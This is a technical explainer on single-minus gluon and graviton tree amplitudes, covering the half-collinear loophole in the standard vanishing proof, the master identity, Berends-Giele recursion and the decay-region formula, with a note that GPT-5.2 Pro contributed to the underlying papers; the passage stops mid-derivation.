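# Extending the GPT-5.2 single-minus gluon amplitude result to gravitons

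## Why single-minus amplitudes were thought to vanish

On 12 February 2026, Alfredo Guevara (Institute for Advanced Study), Alexandru Lupsasca (Vanderbilt University and OpenAI), David Skinner (Cambridge), Andrew Strominger (Harvard) and Kevin Weil (an OpenAI vice president, who signed on behalf of the company) posted a preprint titled *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*. They posted a sequel, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*, on 4 March. The March paper shows that in the simplest approximation to quantum gravity, the amplitude for one graviton of negative helicity and any number of gravitons of positive helicity is nonzero when the momenta line up in a particular way. GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI language model, contributed to both papers. It proposed the gluon paper's main formula, according to the Harvard Gazette (2026). The physicists and Weil then gave it that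 paper and asked for the gravitational counterpart, according to OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026).

A scattering amplitude is a complex number that quantum theory assigns to a set of incoming and outgoing particles with given momenta. Its squared magnitude gives the probability of that interaction. Physicists usually compute an amplitude by adding up algebraic expressions, each represented by a Feynman diagram. In these diagrams, lines stand for particles, and vertices, the points where lines meet, stand for elementary interactions. Diagrams without closed loops give the simplest approximation, called tree level.

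Gluons carry the strong force, which binds quarks inside protons. Gravitons would be the quanta of gravity, though nobody has detected one. Both are massless, and a massless particle spins either along its direction of motion or against it. Its helicity is positive in the first case and negative in the second, with values of ±1 for a gluon and ±2 for a graviton. Calculations are easier if every particle is treated as outgoing, which means reversing the momentum and helicity of each incoming particle. In this convention, an amplitude with one minus and three pluses describes, for instance, two gluons of opposite helicity colliding to produce two gluons of positive helicity.

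At tree level, all-plus amplitudes, which have only positive helicities, vanish. On the standard account, single-minus amplitudes, which have exactly one negative helicity, vanish too. The first nonzero amplitudes have two negative helicities and are called "maximally helicity violating" (MHV). This pattern is the same for gluons and gravitons, but it holds only at tree level. Miller (2026) explains in *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* that one-loop diagrams make the all-plus amplitudes nonzero in both theories.

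### Momenta as pairs of spinors

The argument for the zeros, and the gap in it, are easiest to see in a notation that splits each momentum into two halves. A four-momentum with energy $E$ and spatial components $p_x, p_y, p_z$ fits into a two-by-two matrix,

$$P=\begin{pmatrix} E+p_z & p_x-ip_y\\ p_x+ip_y & E-p_z\end{pmatrix},$$

whose determinant is $E^2-p_x^2-p_y^2-p_z^2$, the squared mass. For a massless particle the determinant is zero, and a two-by-two matrix with zero determinant is the product of a column and a row, $P=\lambda\tilde\lambda$. The two-component objects $\lambda$ and $\tilde\lambda$ are the particle's spinors. Multiplying $\lambda$ by a number $t$ and dividing $\tilde\lambda$ by $t$ leaves the momentum unchanged, so one is free to set the first entry of $\lambda$ to 1. Both papers work in this frame:

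$$\lambda_i=(1,z_i),\qquad \tilde\lambda_i=\omega_i(1,\tilde z_i).$$

Here $\omega_i$ plays the part of an energy, while $z_i$ and $\tilde z_i$ fix the direction of particle $i$.

Two particles' spinors combine into two antisymmetric products, the angle bracket and the square bracket:

$$\langle ij\rangle=z_i-z_j,\qquad [ij]=\omega_i\omega_j(\tilde z_i-\tilde z_j).$$

The determinant of $P_i+P_j$ factorizes into exactly these two, which gives

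$$(p_i+p_j)^2=\langle ij\rangle[ij].$$

This squared pair momentum appears in the denominator of a Feynman diagram wherever particles $i$ and $j$ merge into a single internal line, because each internal line contributes a factor called a propagator, which is one over the squared momentum flowing through the line.

### The argument for zero

Lance Dixon set out the standard argument in his 1995 summer school lectures, *Calculating Scattering Amplitudes Efficiently*, and later textbooks repeat it with small variations. The argument relies on counting and doesn't require computing any diagrams.

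Each external gluon has a polarization vector $\varepsilon_i$ that encodes its helicity. The amplitude is a number and contains each of the $n$ polarization vectors exactly once, so each must form a dot product with a momentum or another polarization vector. The momenta come from the vertices. A three-gluon vertex supplies one momentum and a four-gluon vertex supplies none. A tree diagram with $n$ external gluons has at most $n-2$ vertices and therefore at most $n-2$ momenta to pair with the $n$ polarization vectors, so every term in every diagram must contain at least one product $\varepsilon_i\cdot\varepsilon_j$. The *TASI Lectures on Scattering Amplitudes* (2017) get the same limit from dimensional analysis. The amplitude has mass dimension $4-n$ and at most $n-3$ propagators in the denominator, so the numerator has at most $n-2$ powers of momentum.

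Polarization vectors are not unique, and this is what makes the count useful. Up to constants, a plus gluon $i$ and the minus gluon $n$ have

$$\varepsilon_i^+=\frac{r\,\tilde\lambda_i}{\langle r\,i\rangle},\qquad \varepsilon_n^-=\frac{\lambda_n\,\tilde r}{[n\,\tilde r]},$$

where $r$ and $\tilde r$ are reference spinors that one can choose at will. A different choice changes $\varepsilon_i$ only by a multiple of the gluon's own momentum, which has no effect on the amplitude. If all the plus gluons share one $r$, then each product $\varepsilon_i^+\cdot\varepsilon_j^+$ contains the factor $\langle r\,r\rangle$, which is zero by antisymmetry. The products that involve the minus gluon, $\varepsilon_n^-\cdot\varepsilon_i^+$, contain $\langle n\,r\rangle$.

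Elvang and Huang (2013) finish the proof in *Scattering Amplitudes* by giving every plus gluon the minus gluon's momentum as its reference. In spinor notation, $r=\lambda_n$, so $\langle n\,r\rangle$ is also zero. All the polarization vectors are then orthogonal to one another, so every term contains at least one vanishing product and the amplitude is zero. The argument fails with a second minus gluon because one kind of product survives. Terms with a single such product use exactly the $n-2$ available momenta, so MHV amplitudes can be nonzero.

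The same argument applies to gravitons, with both counts doubled. A graviton's polarization is the product of two gluon polarization vectors, and a gravitational vertex contributes two momenta, where a gluon vertex contributes at most one. Each term therefore has $2n$ polarization vectors and at most $2(n-2)$ momenta, so some of the polarization vectors must be contracted with each other, and the choice $r=\lambda_n$ again makes every term vanish.

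### A denominator that can vanish

With $r=\lambda_n$, the polarization vector of plus gluon $i$ has $\langle n\,i\rangle$ in its denominator, which is harmless for generic momenta. In his lectures, Dixon warns against setting the reference momentum equal to an external momentum in the all-plus case, because that gluon's polarization vector would be singular, but a different choice avoids the problem. The single-minus proof depends on $r=\lambda_n$, so it has no such alternative when *every* angle bracket is zero, which in the frame above means that all the $z_i$ coincide. Then $\lambda_n$ is proportional to every other $\lambda_i$, and the polarization vectors of all the plus gluons are singular.

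A different choice of $r$ keeps the polarization vectors finite. Their products among plus gluons still vanish, but $\langle n\,r\rangle$ does not, so the numerators no longer have to be zero. The squared momentum in any internal line is a sum of terms $\langle ij\rangle[ij]$, each of them zero, so every propagator diverges. The standard proof therefore does not apply to such momenta, which the two papers call half-collinear (all angle brackets zero, square brackets free). The failure of the proof does not yet show that the amplitude is nonzero.

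Miller finds the same gap by a method closer to the one in both papers, and treats gluons and gravitons side by side. He sums all the tree diagrams in which $n-1$ plus particles merge into a single line whose momentum $p_n$ need not yet be massless. The sum has a known closed form, whose denominator depends on the particles' relative arrangement only through angle brackets $\langle ij\rangle$. Multiplying the sum by $p_n^2$ and then letting $p_n^2$ go to zero gives the single-minus amplitude. The sum has no factor of $1/p_n^2$ to cancel the $p_n^2$, so the product vanishes. If all the angle brackets are zero, however, the sum is infinite, and the product takes the indeterminate form zero times infinity.

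There was an older hint that single-minus amplitudes might be nonzero when all the angle brackets vanish. In twistor space, Roger Penrose's reformulation of spacetime, a tree amplitude with $q$ negative-helicity gluons is concentrated on curves of degree $q-1$. For a single minus, the degree is zero and the curve shrinks to a point. Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues (2026) point out in *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* that this corresponds exactly to all the angle brackets vanishing.

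### Where half-collinear momenta exist

In ordinary spacetime, with one time and three space directions, the angle brackets cannot all vanish for real momenta unless the square brackets vanish too. If the components of $p$ are real, the matrix $P$ equals its own conjugate transpose, which relates the two spinors. *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) gives this relation as $\tilde\lambda=\pm\lambda^*$. In the frame used here, $\tilde z_i$ is then the complex conjugate of $z_i$. If all the $z_i$ coincide, so do all the $\tilde z_i$, which means the particles move in parallel and both kinds of bracket vanish.

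Klein signature has two time directions and two space directions. Dropping the two factors of $i$ from the matrix $P$ changes its determinant to $E^2+p_y^2-p_x^2-p_z^2$, the squared length in this signature. The four entries of $P$ then become independent real numbers, and so do $z_i$ and $\tilde z_i$.

In a simple four-particle example, every particle has $z=0$. Three have $\omega=1$, with $\tilde z=0$, $1$ and $5$, and the fourth, the minus particle, has $\omega=-3$ and $\tilde z=2$. When the $z_i$ are equal, momentum conservation requires only that the $\omega_i$ and the products $\omega_i\tilde z_i$ each sum to zero, which they do here. Every angle bracket is zero, but $[1\,2]=-1$, $[2\,3]=-4$ and $[3\,4]=-9$.

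Complex momenta also make the two spinors independent, and the abstracts of both preprints mention them alongside Klein space. But Brandhuber and colleagues stress that the familiar claim that these amplitudes vanish remains true for complex momenta, because the amplitude is then treated as an ordinary function with poles, and that function is zero. The nonzero part, which is not an ordinary function, appears only when the momenta lie on a real slice such as Klein space.

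### An amplitude made of delta functions

It is a distribution, an object that yields a number only after integration against a smooth function. The standard example is the delta function $\delta(s)$, which is zero everywhere except at $s=0$ and has total integral one. Distributions enter amplitudes through a detail that tree-level calculations usually leave out. The propagator is really $1/(s+i\epsilon)$, with a small positive $\epsilon$ that goes to zero at the end, and for real $s$

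$$\frac{1}{s+i\epsilon}=\mathrm{PV}\,\frac1s-i\pi\,\delta(s).$$

PV stands for the principal value, which is $1/s$ with a symmetric gap cut out around $s=0$. Away from $s=0$, the delta function is zero and we can ignore $\epsilon$.

Two denominators are enough to see how a sum that is zero nearly everywhere can leave something behind. Take two nonzero real constants $c$, $d$ and two variables $u$, $v$ that satisfy $cu+dv=0$. Ordinary algebra gives

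$$\frac{c}{v}+\frac{d}{u}=\frac{cu+dv}{uv}=0 .$$

With the $i\epsilon$ restored, and the constraint written as a delta function, the result is instead

$$\delta(cu+dv)\left(\frac{c}{v+i\epsilon}+\frac{d}{u+i\epsilon}\right)=-i\pi\,\big(\mathrm{sg}(c)+\mathrm{sg}(d)\big)\,\delta(u)\,\delta(v),$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ is the sign, $+1$ or $-1$. The principal values cancel against each other, just as the algebra suggests. The delta functions cancel only if $c$ and $d$ have opposite signs. What survives sits at the single point where both denominators vanish, and its size depends on signs alone. A single-minus gluon amplitude is this situation with more denominators: zero for generic momenta, with a remainder on the half-collinear ones.

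According to Brandhuber and colleagues, all tree amplitudes in Klein signature, including the MHV ones, pick up delta-function terms of this kind at half-collinear momenta. These terms go unnoticed because people evaluate amplitudes at generic momenta, drop the $i\epsilon$ and write down the rational function that remains. For single-minus amplitudes that rational function is zero, so only the delta-function terms are left. BCFW recursion, the standard modern shortcut, could not have found them either. It builds large tree amplitudes out of small ones by shifting the momenta with a complex parameter and using the isolated parameter values at which a propagator diverges. At half-collinear momenta the shifted propagators are singular for every value of the parameter, so there are no isolated values to use.

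*Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS4* (2026) supports the four-gluon case with a separate calculation. It starts from a theory of gluons in anti-de Sitter space, a curved spacetime, where the flat-space amplitude appears as the coefficient of a particular singularity. That coefficient vanishes for generic momenta but becomes singular at half-collinear momenta, where, with the $i\epsilon$ included, it reproduces the single-minus amplitude of the February paper.

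### The three-particle case and the stripped amplitude

One member of the family was never in doubt. The textbook *Scattering Amplitudes in Quantum Field Theory* (2023) restricts its vanishing proof to more than three particles, and with reason. Three massless momenta that add up to zero have pairwise squared momenta $\langle ij\rangle[ij]=0$. For real momenta in ordinary spacetime all the brackets then vanish. For complex ones, as *A brief introduction to modern amplitude methods* (2013) explains, it is enough that the three $\lambda_i$ are proportional, and the square brackets can stay nonzero. So three particles can be half-collinear without any condition beyond momentum conservation, and their single-minus amplitude has long been a basic building block. With particle 3 as the minus particle, and up to constants and an overall sign, Miller gives it as

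$$\text{gluons: }\ \frac{[1\,2]^3}{[2\,3][3\,1]},\qquad\qquad \text{gravitons: }\ \frac{[1\,2]^6}{[2\,3]^2[3\,1]^2}.$$

A short calculation puts these in the form that both papers use for any number of particles. An amplitude always comes with four delta functions that enforce momentum conservation. In the frame above, two of them set $\tilde\lambda_1+\tilde\lambda_2+\tilde\lambda_3=0$, from which it follows that $[1\,2]=[2\,3]=[3\,1]$. The expressions above then shrink to $[1\,2]$ for gluons and $[1\,2]^2$ for gravitons. The other two delta functions become

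$$\frac{\delta(z_1-z_3)\,\delta(z_2-z_3)}{|[1\,2]|}.$$

After division by $|[1\,2]|$, the gluon amplitude leaves behind only the sign of $[1\,2]$, and the graviton amplitude leaves $|[1\,2]|$.

These leftovers are the simplest stripped amplitudes. For $n$ gluons the full amplitude has the structure

$$\mathcal A_n=i^{\,2-n}\;\frac{\langle r\,n\rangle^{n+1}}{\prod_{a<n}\langle r\,a\rangle}\;A_{1\cdots n}\;\prod_{a<n}\delta(\langle n\,a\rangle)\;\delta^{2}\Big(\sum_i\langle r\,i\rangle\tilde\lambda_i\Big),$$

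apart from powers of $2\pi$ and the coupling constant. The fraction is the helicity prefactor, which equals 1 in the frame of the two papers. The first group of delta functions confines the momenta to the half-collinear set and the last two complete momentum conservation. The factor that remains, $A_{1\cdots n}$, is the stripped amplitude, and it contains all the information about how the interaction depends on the square brackets. For gluons it takes only whole-number values and jumps where certain combinations of square brackets change sign; for the four momenta in the example above it equals 1.

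The delta functions also show how special these configurations are. There are $n+1$ of them, compared with the four that every amplitude carries for momentum conservation. The numbers agree for three particles, and each further particle adds one condition. A four-particle single-minus amplitude is therefore nonzero only where the momenta satisfy one condition beyond conservation, and a five-particle amplitude only where they satisfy two. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) announced the gluon result as an interaction that "many physicists expected would not occur". That expectation was correct for generic momenta in both Klein signature and our own, and the textbook proofs of it remain valid.

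The March paper reuses the February paper's argument, with the same loophole and the same half-collinear set of momenta. Brandhuber and colleagues, who extend both results to supersymmetric theories, use one set of delta functions for the two. The helicity prefactor is different, however. Rescaling a particle's $\lambda$ by $t$ and its $\tilde\lambda$ by $1/t$ multiplies a gluon amplitude by $t^{-2}$ for a plus gluon and by $t^{2}$ for a minus one. A graviton has twice the helicity, so the powers are $t^{-4}$ and $t^{4}$, and the prefactor must account for the difference. The prefactor drops out in the chosen frame, and the remaining task is to find the graviton's stripped amplitude, $M_{1\cdots n}$, for more than three particles. The three-particle value is $|[1\,2]|$.

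## The gluon result that served as the template

For three gluons, the stripped amplitude is the sign of $[1\,2]$. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) finds the amplitude for more gluons by summing the tree diagrams and keeping the $i\epsilon$ in every propagator. The result is a recursion for all half-collinear momenta and a short product formula for one region of them.

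### Colour ordering and the Berends-Giele recursion

Gluons carry colour, the strong-force counterpart of electric charge. A tree amplitude for $n$ gluons is a sum over the $(n-1)!$ ways to arrange them around a circle. Each arrangement contributes a factor that depends only on the colours, multiplied by a colour-ordered amplitude that depends only on the momenta and helicities. In a colour-ordered amplitude, gluons can merge only with their neighbours on the circle, so far fewer diagrams contribute. The stripped amplitude $A_{1\cdots n}$ belongs to the ordering $1,2,\dots,n$, and another ordering of the same momenta generally gives a different value.

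In 1988, Frits Berends and Walter Giele published a recursion that organises the diagrams. Let $\mathcal F_{1\cdots m}$ be the sum of all diagrams in which gluons 1 to $m$ merge into a single line whose momentum need not be massless. The final merger joins a line carrying the first $j$ gluons to a line carrying the rest. Summing over $j$ gives

$$\mathcal F_{1\cdots m}=\sum_{j=1}^{m-1}\frac{[1\cdots j,\;j{+}1\cdots m]\;\mathcal F_{1\cdots j}\,\mathcal F_{j+1\cdots m}}{p_{1\cdots m}^2+i\epsilon},$$

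with $\mathcal F_i=1$ for a single gluon. A string of labels inside a bracket stands for the sum of those gluons' $\tilde\lambda$ spinors, so $[1\cdots j,\,j{+}1\cdots m]$ is the square bracket of two sums.

The recursion takes this simple form when all the merging gluons have positive helicity. Each merger then contributes one power of the square bracket, compared with two for gravitons. The same equation governs self-dual Yang-Mills theory, a restricted version of the theory of gluons. To get the single-minus amplitude, one sets $m=n-1$, multiplies by $-ip_n^2$ and lets $p_n^2$ go to zero. The remaining line then becomes the minus gluon, $n$.

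For generic momenta the recursion has a solution with a single term, the open Parke-Taylor chain:

$$\mathrm{PT}_{1\cdots m}=\prod_{k=1}^{m-1}\frac{[k,k{+}1]}{p_{k,k+1}^2+i\epsilon}=\prod_{k=1}^{m-1}\frac{1}{z_k-z_{k+1}+i\epsilon\,\mathrm{sg}_{k,k+1}},$$

where $\mathrm{sg}_{ij}$ is the sign of $[ij]$. The Parke-Taylor factor in MHV amplitudes is a similar product that runs all the way around the circle. Here the circle is open because one line is not yet massless.

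It takes only a few lines to check that the chain solves the recursion. The product $\mathrm{PT}_{1\cdots j}\,\mathrm{PT}_{j+1\cdots m}$ lacks the link between $j$ and $j+1$, so for generic momenta it equals $(z_j-z_{j+1})\,\mathrm{PT}_{1\cdots m}$. The recursion therefore holds if

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m-1}(z_j-z_{j+1})\,[1\cdots j,\;j{+}1\cdots m]=p_{1\cdots m}^2 .$$

In this sum, each $[ab]$ with $a<b$ is multiplied by the total of the steps from $z_a$ to $z_b$, which is $z_a-z_b=\langle ab\rangle$. The sum of $\langle ab\rangle[ab]$ over all pairs is the squared total momentum.

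The $p^2$ in the numerator then cancels the propagator, and the amplitude vanishes for the reason Miller gives. But this cancellation ignores the $i\epsilon$, so it cannot be trusted at half-collinear momenta, where all the denominators are zero.

### The master identity

Guevara and colleagues handle that case with what they call the master identity, which extends the two-denominator example given earlier to any number $N$ of denominators. With delta functions normalised to have total integral $2\pi$, the convention of both papers, it reads

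$$\delta\Big(\sum_{k=1}^N a_kb_k\Big)\sum_{i=1}^N a_i\prod_{j\neq i}\frac{1}{b_j+i\epsilon}=i^{\,1-N}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^N\Theta(a_i)-\prod_{i=1}^N\Theta(-a_i)\Big]\prod_{i=1}^N\delta(b_i).$$

Here $\Theta$ is the step function, which is 1 for positive arguments and 0 for negative ones. Without the $i\epsilon$, the sum on the left is $\sum a_ib_i$ divided by the product of all the $b_i$, and the constraint makes it zero. With the $i\epsilon$, a term remains at the point where every $b_i$ is zero. Its coefficient in square brackets is $+1$ if all the $a_i$ are positive, $-1$ if all are negative, and 0 if the signs are mixed.

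For $N=2$ the square bracket equals $\tfrac12(\mathrm{sg}(a_1)+\mathrm{sg}(a_2))$, and the identity is the earlier example with $a_1,a_2$ in place of $c,d$ and $b_1,b_2$ in place of $u,v$. Splitting each denominator into a principal value and a delta function proves that case. With more denominators, this approach produces products of many principal values and delta functions, so the general proof instead treats the $b_i$ as energies and Fourier transforms to the corresponding times $t_i$.

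The delta function on the left becomes an integral over an auxiliary variable $\gamma$. Up to constants, each factor $1/(b_j+i\epsilon)$ becomes a step function $\Theta(\gamma a_j-t_j)$. In the $i$-th term, the factor with $b_i$ is missing, and the transform gives $a_i\,\delta(\gamma a_i-t_i)$ in its place. That is the derivative of $\Theta(\gamma a_i-t_i)$ with respect to $\gamma$. The sum over $i$ is therefore what the product rule gives for the derivative of all the step functions multiplied together, and the integral depends only on the endpoints:

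$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}d\gamma\;\frac{\partial}{\partial\gamma}\prod_{i=1}^N\Theta(\gamma a_i-t_i)=\prod_{i=1}^N\Theta(a_i)-\prod_{i=1}^N\Theta(-a_i).$$

The times $t_i$ have dropped out, so transforming back produces delta functions of the $b_i$, which gives the right-hand side of the identity.

### The contact term and the two vertices

To apply the identity to the Parke-Taylor chain, take the squared momenta of neighbouring pairs as the first $m-1$ of the $b$'s and the squared total momentum as the last:

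$$b_r=p_{r,r+1}^2,\qquad b_m=p_{1\cdots m}^2,\qquad a_m=\prod_{\ell=1}^{m-1}[\ell,\ell{+}1],\qquad a_r=-\frac{[1\cdots r,\;r{+}1\cdots m]}{[r,r{+}1]}\,a_m .$$

The telescoping sum above guarantees that $\sum a_kb_k=0$. The master identity then turns the generic solution of the recursion into an equation that also holds at half-collinear momenta:

$$\mathrm{PT}_{1\cdots m}=\delta_{1\cdots m}V_{1\cdots m}+\sum_{j=1}^{m-1}\frac{[1\cdots j,\;j{+}1\cdots m]\;\mathrm{PT}_{1\cdots j}\,\mathrm{PT}_{j+1\cdots m}}{p_{1\cdots m}^2+i\epsilon}.$$

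The new piece, $\delta_{1\cdots m}V_{1\cdots m}$, is a contact term: it exists only where the $z$'s of all $m$ gluons coincide. The symbol $\delta_{1\cdots m}$ stands for $i^{1-m}$ times the delta functions that set neighbouring $z$'s equal. The coefficient is the square bracket from the master identity, so it is $\pm1$ if all the $a$'s share a sign and zero otherwise. Written out,

$$V_{1\cdots m}=\prod_{k=1}^{m-1}\mathrm{sg}_{k,k+1}\;\Theta\!\left(-\frac{[1\cdots k,\;k{+}1\cdots m]}{[k,k{+}1]}\right).$$

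For a single gluon, $V=1$. For two gluons, the ratio inside the step function equals 1, so $V_{12}=0$ and there is no contact term. Nonzero contact terms first appear with three gluons.

A second vertex, $\bar V$, has the same formula as $V$ but with a plus sign inside the step function. It is the coefficient when the propagator of the total momentum has $-i\epsilon$ instead of $+i\epsilon$. For two gluons, $\bar V_{12}=\mathrm{sg}_{12}$. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*, call the gravitational counterparts of $V$ and $\bar V$ the retarded and advanced vertices. Physicists use these words for solutions of wave equations that run forward and backward in time, respectively.

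### Preamplitudes and the on-shell recursion

Because of the contact terms, the Parke-Taylor chain alone no longer solves the Berends-Giele recursion. The full solution also allows groups of neighbouring gluons to be half-collinear among themselves. Such a group behaves like one gluon with $\tilde\lambda$ equal to the group's sum. Cut the list $1,\dots,m$ into consecutive blocks $S_1|S_2|\cdots|S_A$ and let $K_a$ be the total $\tilde\lambda$ of block $S_a$. The solution is then

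$$\mathcal F_{1\cdots m}=\sum_{S_1|\cdots|S_A}\mathrm{PT}_{K_1\cdots K_A}\prod_{a=1}^{A}\bar A_{S_a}\,\delta_{S_a}.$$

The sum runs over all ordered partitions, meaning all the ways to cut the list into blocks without reordering it. Each block's weight $\bar A_S$ is its preamplitude.

Substituting this expression into the recursion fixes the preamplitudes. For every partition with at least two blocks, the recursion returns the Parke-Taylor chain of the blocks minus a contact term. The contact terms must add up to the contribution in which the whole list forms one block, which requires

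$$\bar A_i=1,\qquad \bar A_{ij}=0,\qquad \bar A_{S}=-\sum_{\substack{S=S_1|\cdots|S_A\\ A\ge3}}V_{K_1\cdots K_A}\prod_{a=1}^{A}\bar A_{S_a}.$$

The last formula applies to lists of three or more gluons. Partitions into two blocks contribute nothing because $V$ is zero for two blocks, so the preamplitude of three gluons, for example, is $-V_{123}$.

All that remains is to make the last line massless. The formula that does this is

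$$\frac{1}{x-i\epsilon}-\frac{1}{x+i\epsilon}=i\,\delta(x),$$

because the delta function imposes $p_n^2=0$ and the two terms on the left are the two propagators behind $\bar V$ and $V$. The Parke-Taylor chain therefore leaves the difference $V-\bar V$, and the stripped amplitude is

$$A_{1\cdots n}=-\sum_{\substack{(1\cdots n-1)=S_1|\cdots|S_A\\ A\ge1}}\big(V_{K_1\cdots K_A}-\bar V_{K_1\cdots K_A}\big)\prod_{a=1}^{A}\bar A_{S_a}.$$

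This is the on-shell recursion. It contains only signs and step functions of the square brackets, with no angle brackets, propagators or $i\epsilon$, but it is equivalent to summing the Feynman diagrams.

In *Gluons and Knots*, Guevara (2026) later wrote the solution more compactly as a sum over planar trees. Each tree has one $\bar V$ at its root and a factor of $-V$ at every other vertex. The $V$ terms at the root drop out because they sum to zero by the definition of the preamplitudes.

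### From three gluons to six

With three gluons the list $(1,2)$ has only one useful partition, and the recursion gives $A_{123}=\bar V_{12}=\mathrm{sg}_{12}$, as it should. With four, every partition that contains a pair drops out, which leaves $A_{1234}=\bar V_{123}-V_{123}$. The difference of the two products of step functions is half a sum of two signs, and momentum conservation turns $[1,23]$ into $[4\,1]$ and $[12,3]$ into $[3\,4]$. The result is

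$$A_{1234}=\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{sg}_{12}\,\mathrm{sg}_{34}+\mathrm{sg}_{23}\,\mathrm{sg}_{41}\big).$$

The two terms either agree or cancel, so the value is $+1$, $-1$ or 0.

This expression does not show which gluon has negative helicity. Brandhuber and colleagues explain why with their supersymmetric extension of the result, in which amplitudes with different particle assignments share one stripped amplitude in the chosen frame. Labeling the minus gluon 1, as the gluon paper does, therefore does not affect the value. *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories* (2026) reproduces examples of the half-collinear amplitudes in light-cone gauge, a different way of fixing the redundancy in the description of a gluon.

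At five gluons the preamplitudes begin to matter. Working through the partitions of $(1,2,3,4)$ gives

$$A_{12345}=\bar V_{1234}-V_{1234}-\mathrm{sg}_{45}V_{123}-\mathrm{sg}_{51}V_{234}.$$

Written using only signs, this becomes eight terms with an overall factor of $\tfrac14$. The terms include signs of sums, such as $\mathrm{sg}_{12,34}$, the sign of $[12,34]$. The six-gluon expression has 32 terms, and Guevara and colleagues write below it that "a more concise formula is needed".

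Much of the complexity comes from the number of cases a single expression must cover. The stripped amplitude can jump where a square bracket of partial sums vanishes, and these walls divide momentum space into chambers. Guevara counts 24 chambers for five gluons, 209 for six and 3,424 for seven, treating chambers that differ by a cyclic relabelling as one.

He also shows that many of the walls in the February formula are spurious, meaning that individual terms jump there but the total does not. At a genuine wall of the basic type, all but one of the gluons split into two groups whose total $\tilde\lambda$'s point in the same direction. The jump is, up to a sign, the product of the two groups' amplitudes. An ordinary amplitude factors into a similar product when a propagator diverges.

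The stripped amplitude can exceed 1 in magnitude. With five gluons, its magnitude is 2 when the $\tilde\lambda$'s, laid end to end in the plane, trace a regular five-pointed star. For the corresponding stars with seven and nine gluons, the magnitudes are 5 and 14, the next Catalan numbers. An exhaustive check found no larger magnitudes for five, seven or nine gluons.

### The formula in the decay region

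The amplitude becomes simpler if, in some frame, the minus gluon comes in and all the others go out, so that $\omega_n<0$ and $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_{n-1}>0$. The condition refers to a frame because, with two time directions, the sign of an energy depends on the frame. The same region can be described without frames as the set of momenta for which some straight line through the origin of the $\tilde\lambda$ plane has $\tilde\lambda_n$ on one side and all the other $\tilde\lambda$'s on the other. Guevara and colleagues treat this configuration as the decay of one gluon into $n-1$ others.

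In this decay region the stripped amplitude is a product of $n-2$ factors:

$$A_{1\cdots n}=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-2}}\prod_{m=1}^{n-2}\big(\mathrm{sg}_{m,m+1}+\mathrm{sg}_{n,1\cdots m}\big).$$

With its share of the powers of 2, each factor is $\tfrac12(\pm1\pm1)$, so the amplitude can only be $+1$, $-1$ or 0.

The two signs in a factor compare values of $\tilde z$. For outgoing gluons, $\mathrm{sg}_{m,m+1}$ is the sign of $\tilde z_m-\tilde z_{m+1}$, so it is positive if $\tilde z$ decreases from gluon $m$ to gluon $m+1$ and negative if it increases. Momentum conservation makes $\tilde z_n$ the average of the outgoing $\tilde z$'s, weighted by $\omega$. The sign $\mathrm{sg}_{n,1\cdots m}$ is positive if the same weighted average over only the first $m$ gluons is above $\tilde z_n$, and negative if it is below.

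A factor is nonzero only if the two signs agree. So the next step must go up when the average so far is below the overall average, and down when it is above. If any step breaks this rule, the amplitude is zero. Otherwise it is $+1$ for an even number of upward steps and $-1$ for an odd number.

The four-particle example from earlier, with $\omega=1$ and $\tilde z=0$, $1$ and $5$ for the outgoing gluons and $\omega_4=-3$, $\tilde z_4=2$ for the minus gluon, lies in this region. Four gluons have only three distinct orderings, apart from rotations and reflections of the circle:

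| Ordering | Outgoing $\tilde z$ in order | Factor $m=1$ | Factor $m=2$ | Stripped amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1234 | 0, 1, 5 | $-1-1=-2$ | $-1-1=-2$ | $+1$ |
| 1324 | 0, 5, 1 | $-1-1=-2$ | $+1+1=+2$ | $-1$ |
| 2134 | 1, 0, 5 | $+1-1=0$ | $-1-1=-2$ | $0$ |

In the ordering 1324, for instance, the path starts at 0, below the average of 2, and correctly moves up to 5. The average of 0 and 5 is 2.5, which is above 2, and the path correctly moves down to 1. The path has one upward step, so the amplitude is $-1$. The path for the ordering 2134 starts at 1 and moves down when it should move up. The general four-gluon expression gives the same three values.

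The weights matter as well as the order. If the gluon at $\tilde z=0$ had $\omega=4$ instead of 1, the overall average and the average of the gluons at 0 and 5 would both be 1, so the momenta would lie on a wall for the ordering 1324. If $\omega$ were larger still, the path 0, 5, 1 would break the rule at its second step and the amplitude would be zero.

### A proof in three steps

The proof starts by showing that $V$ vanishes for any set of two or more outgoing gluons. Cut the ordered list after gluon $k$ and call the two parts $L$ and $R$, with total weights $\Omega_L$ and $\Omega_R$ and weighted averages $\tilde z_L$ and $\tilde z_R$. For $V$ to be nonzero, $\tilde z_L-\tilde z_R$ and $\tilde z_k-\tilde z_{k+1}$ would need opposite signs at every cut. The telescoping argument used for the Parke-Taylor chain, with $\tilde z$ in place of $z$, rules this out:

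$$\sum_k\Omega_L\Omega_R\,(\tilde z_L-\tilde z_R)(\tilde z_k-\tilde z_{k+1})=\sum_{a<b}\omega_a\omega_b\,(\tilde z_a-\tilde z_b)^2 .$$

All the weights are positive, so the right-hand side is positive and at least one term on the left must be positive too. At the cut for that term, the two differences have the same sign, so the step function is zero and the product vanishes. The gluon paper interprets this as a causality condition and compares it with the largest-time equation, a related result in time-ordered perturbation theory.

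The recursion then collapses. A block of outgoing gluons again has positive total weight, so the same argument applies when the vertex joins blocks instead of single gluons. Every term in the definition of a preamplitude contains such a $V$, so all preamplitudes of two or more gluons are zero. In the on-shell recursion, only the partition into single gluons survives, and its $V$ vanishes as well. What remains is

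$$A_{1\cdots n}=\bar V_{1\cdots n-1}.$$

Evaluating $\bar V$ takes one more use of momentum conservation, which turns $[1\cdots m,\,m{+}1\cdots n{-}1]$ into $[n,\,1\cdots m]$. Each factor of $\bar V$ is then a sign times a step function, and $\Theta(x)=\tfrac12(1+\mathrm{sg}(x))$ gives

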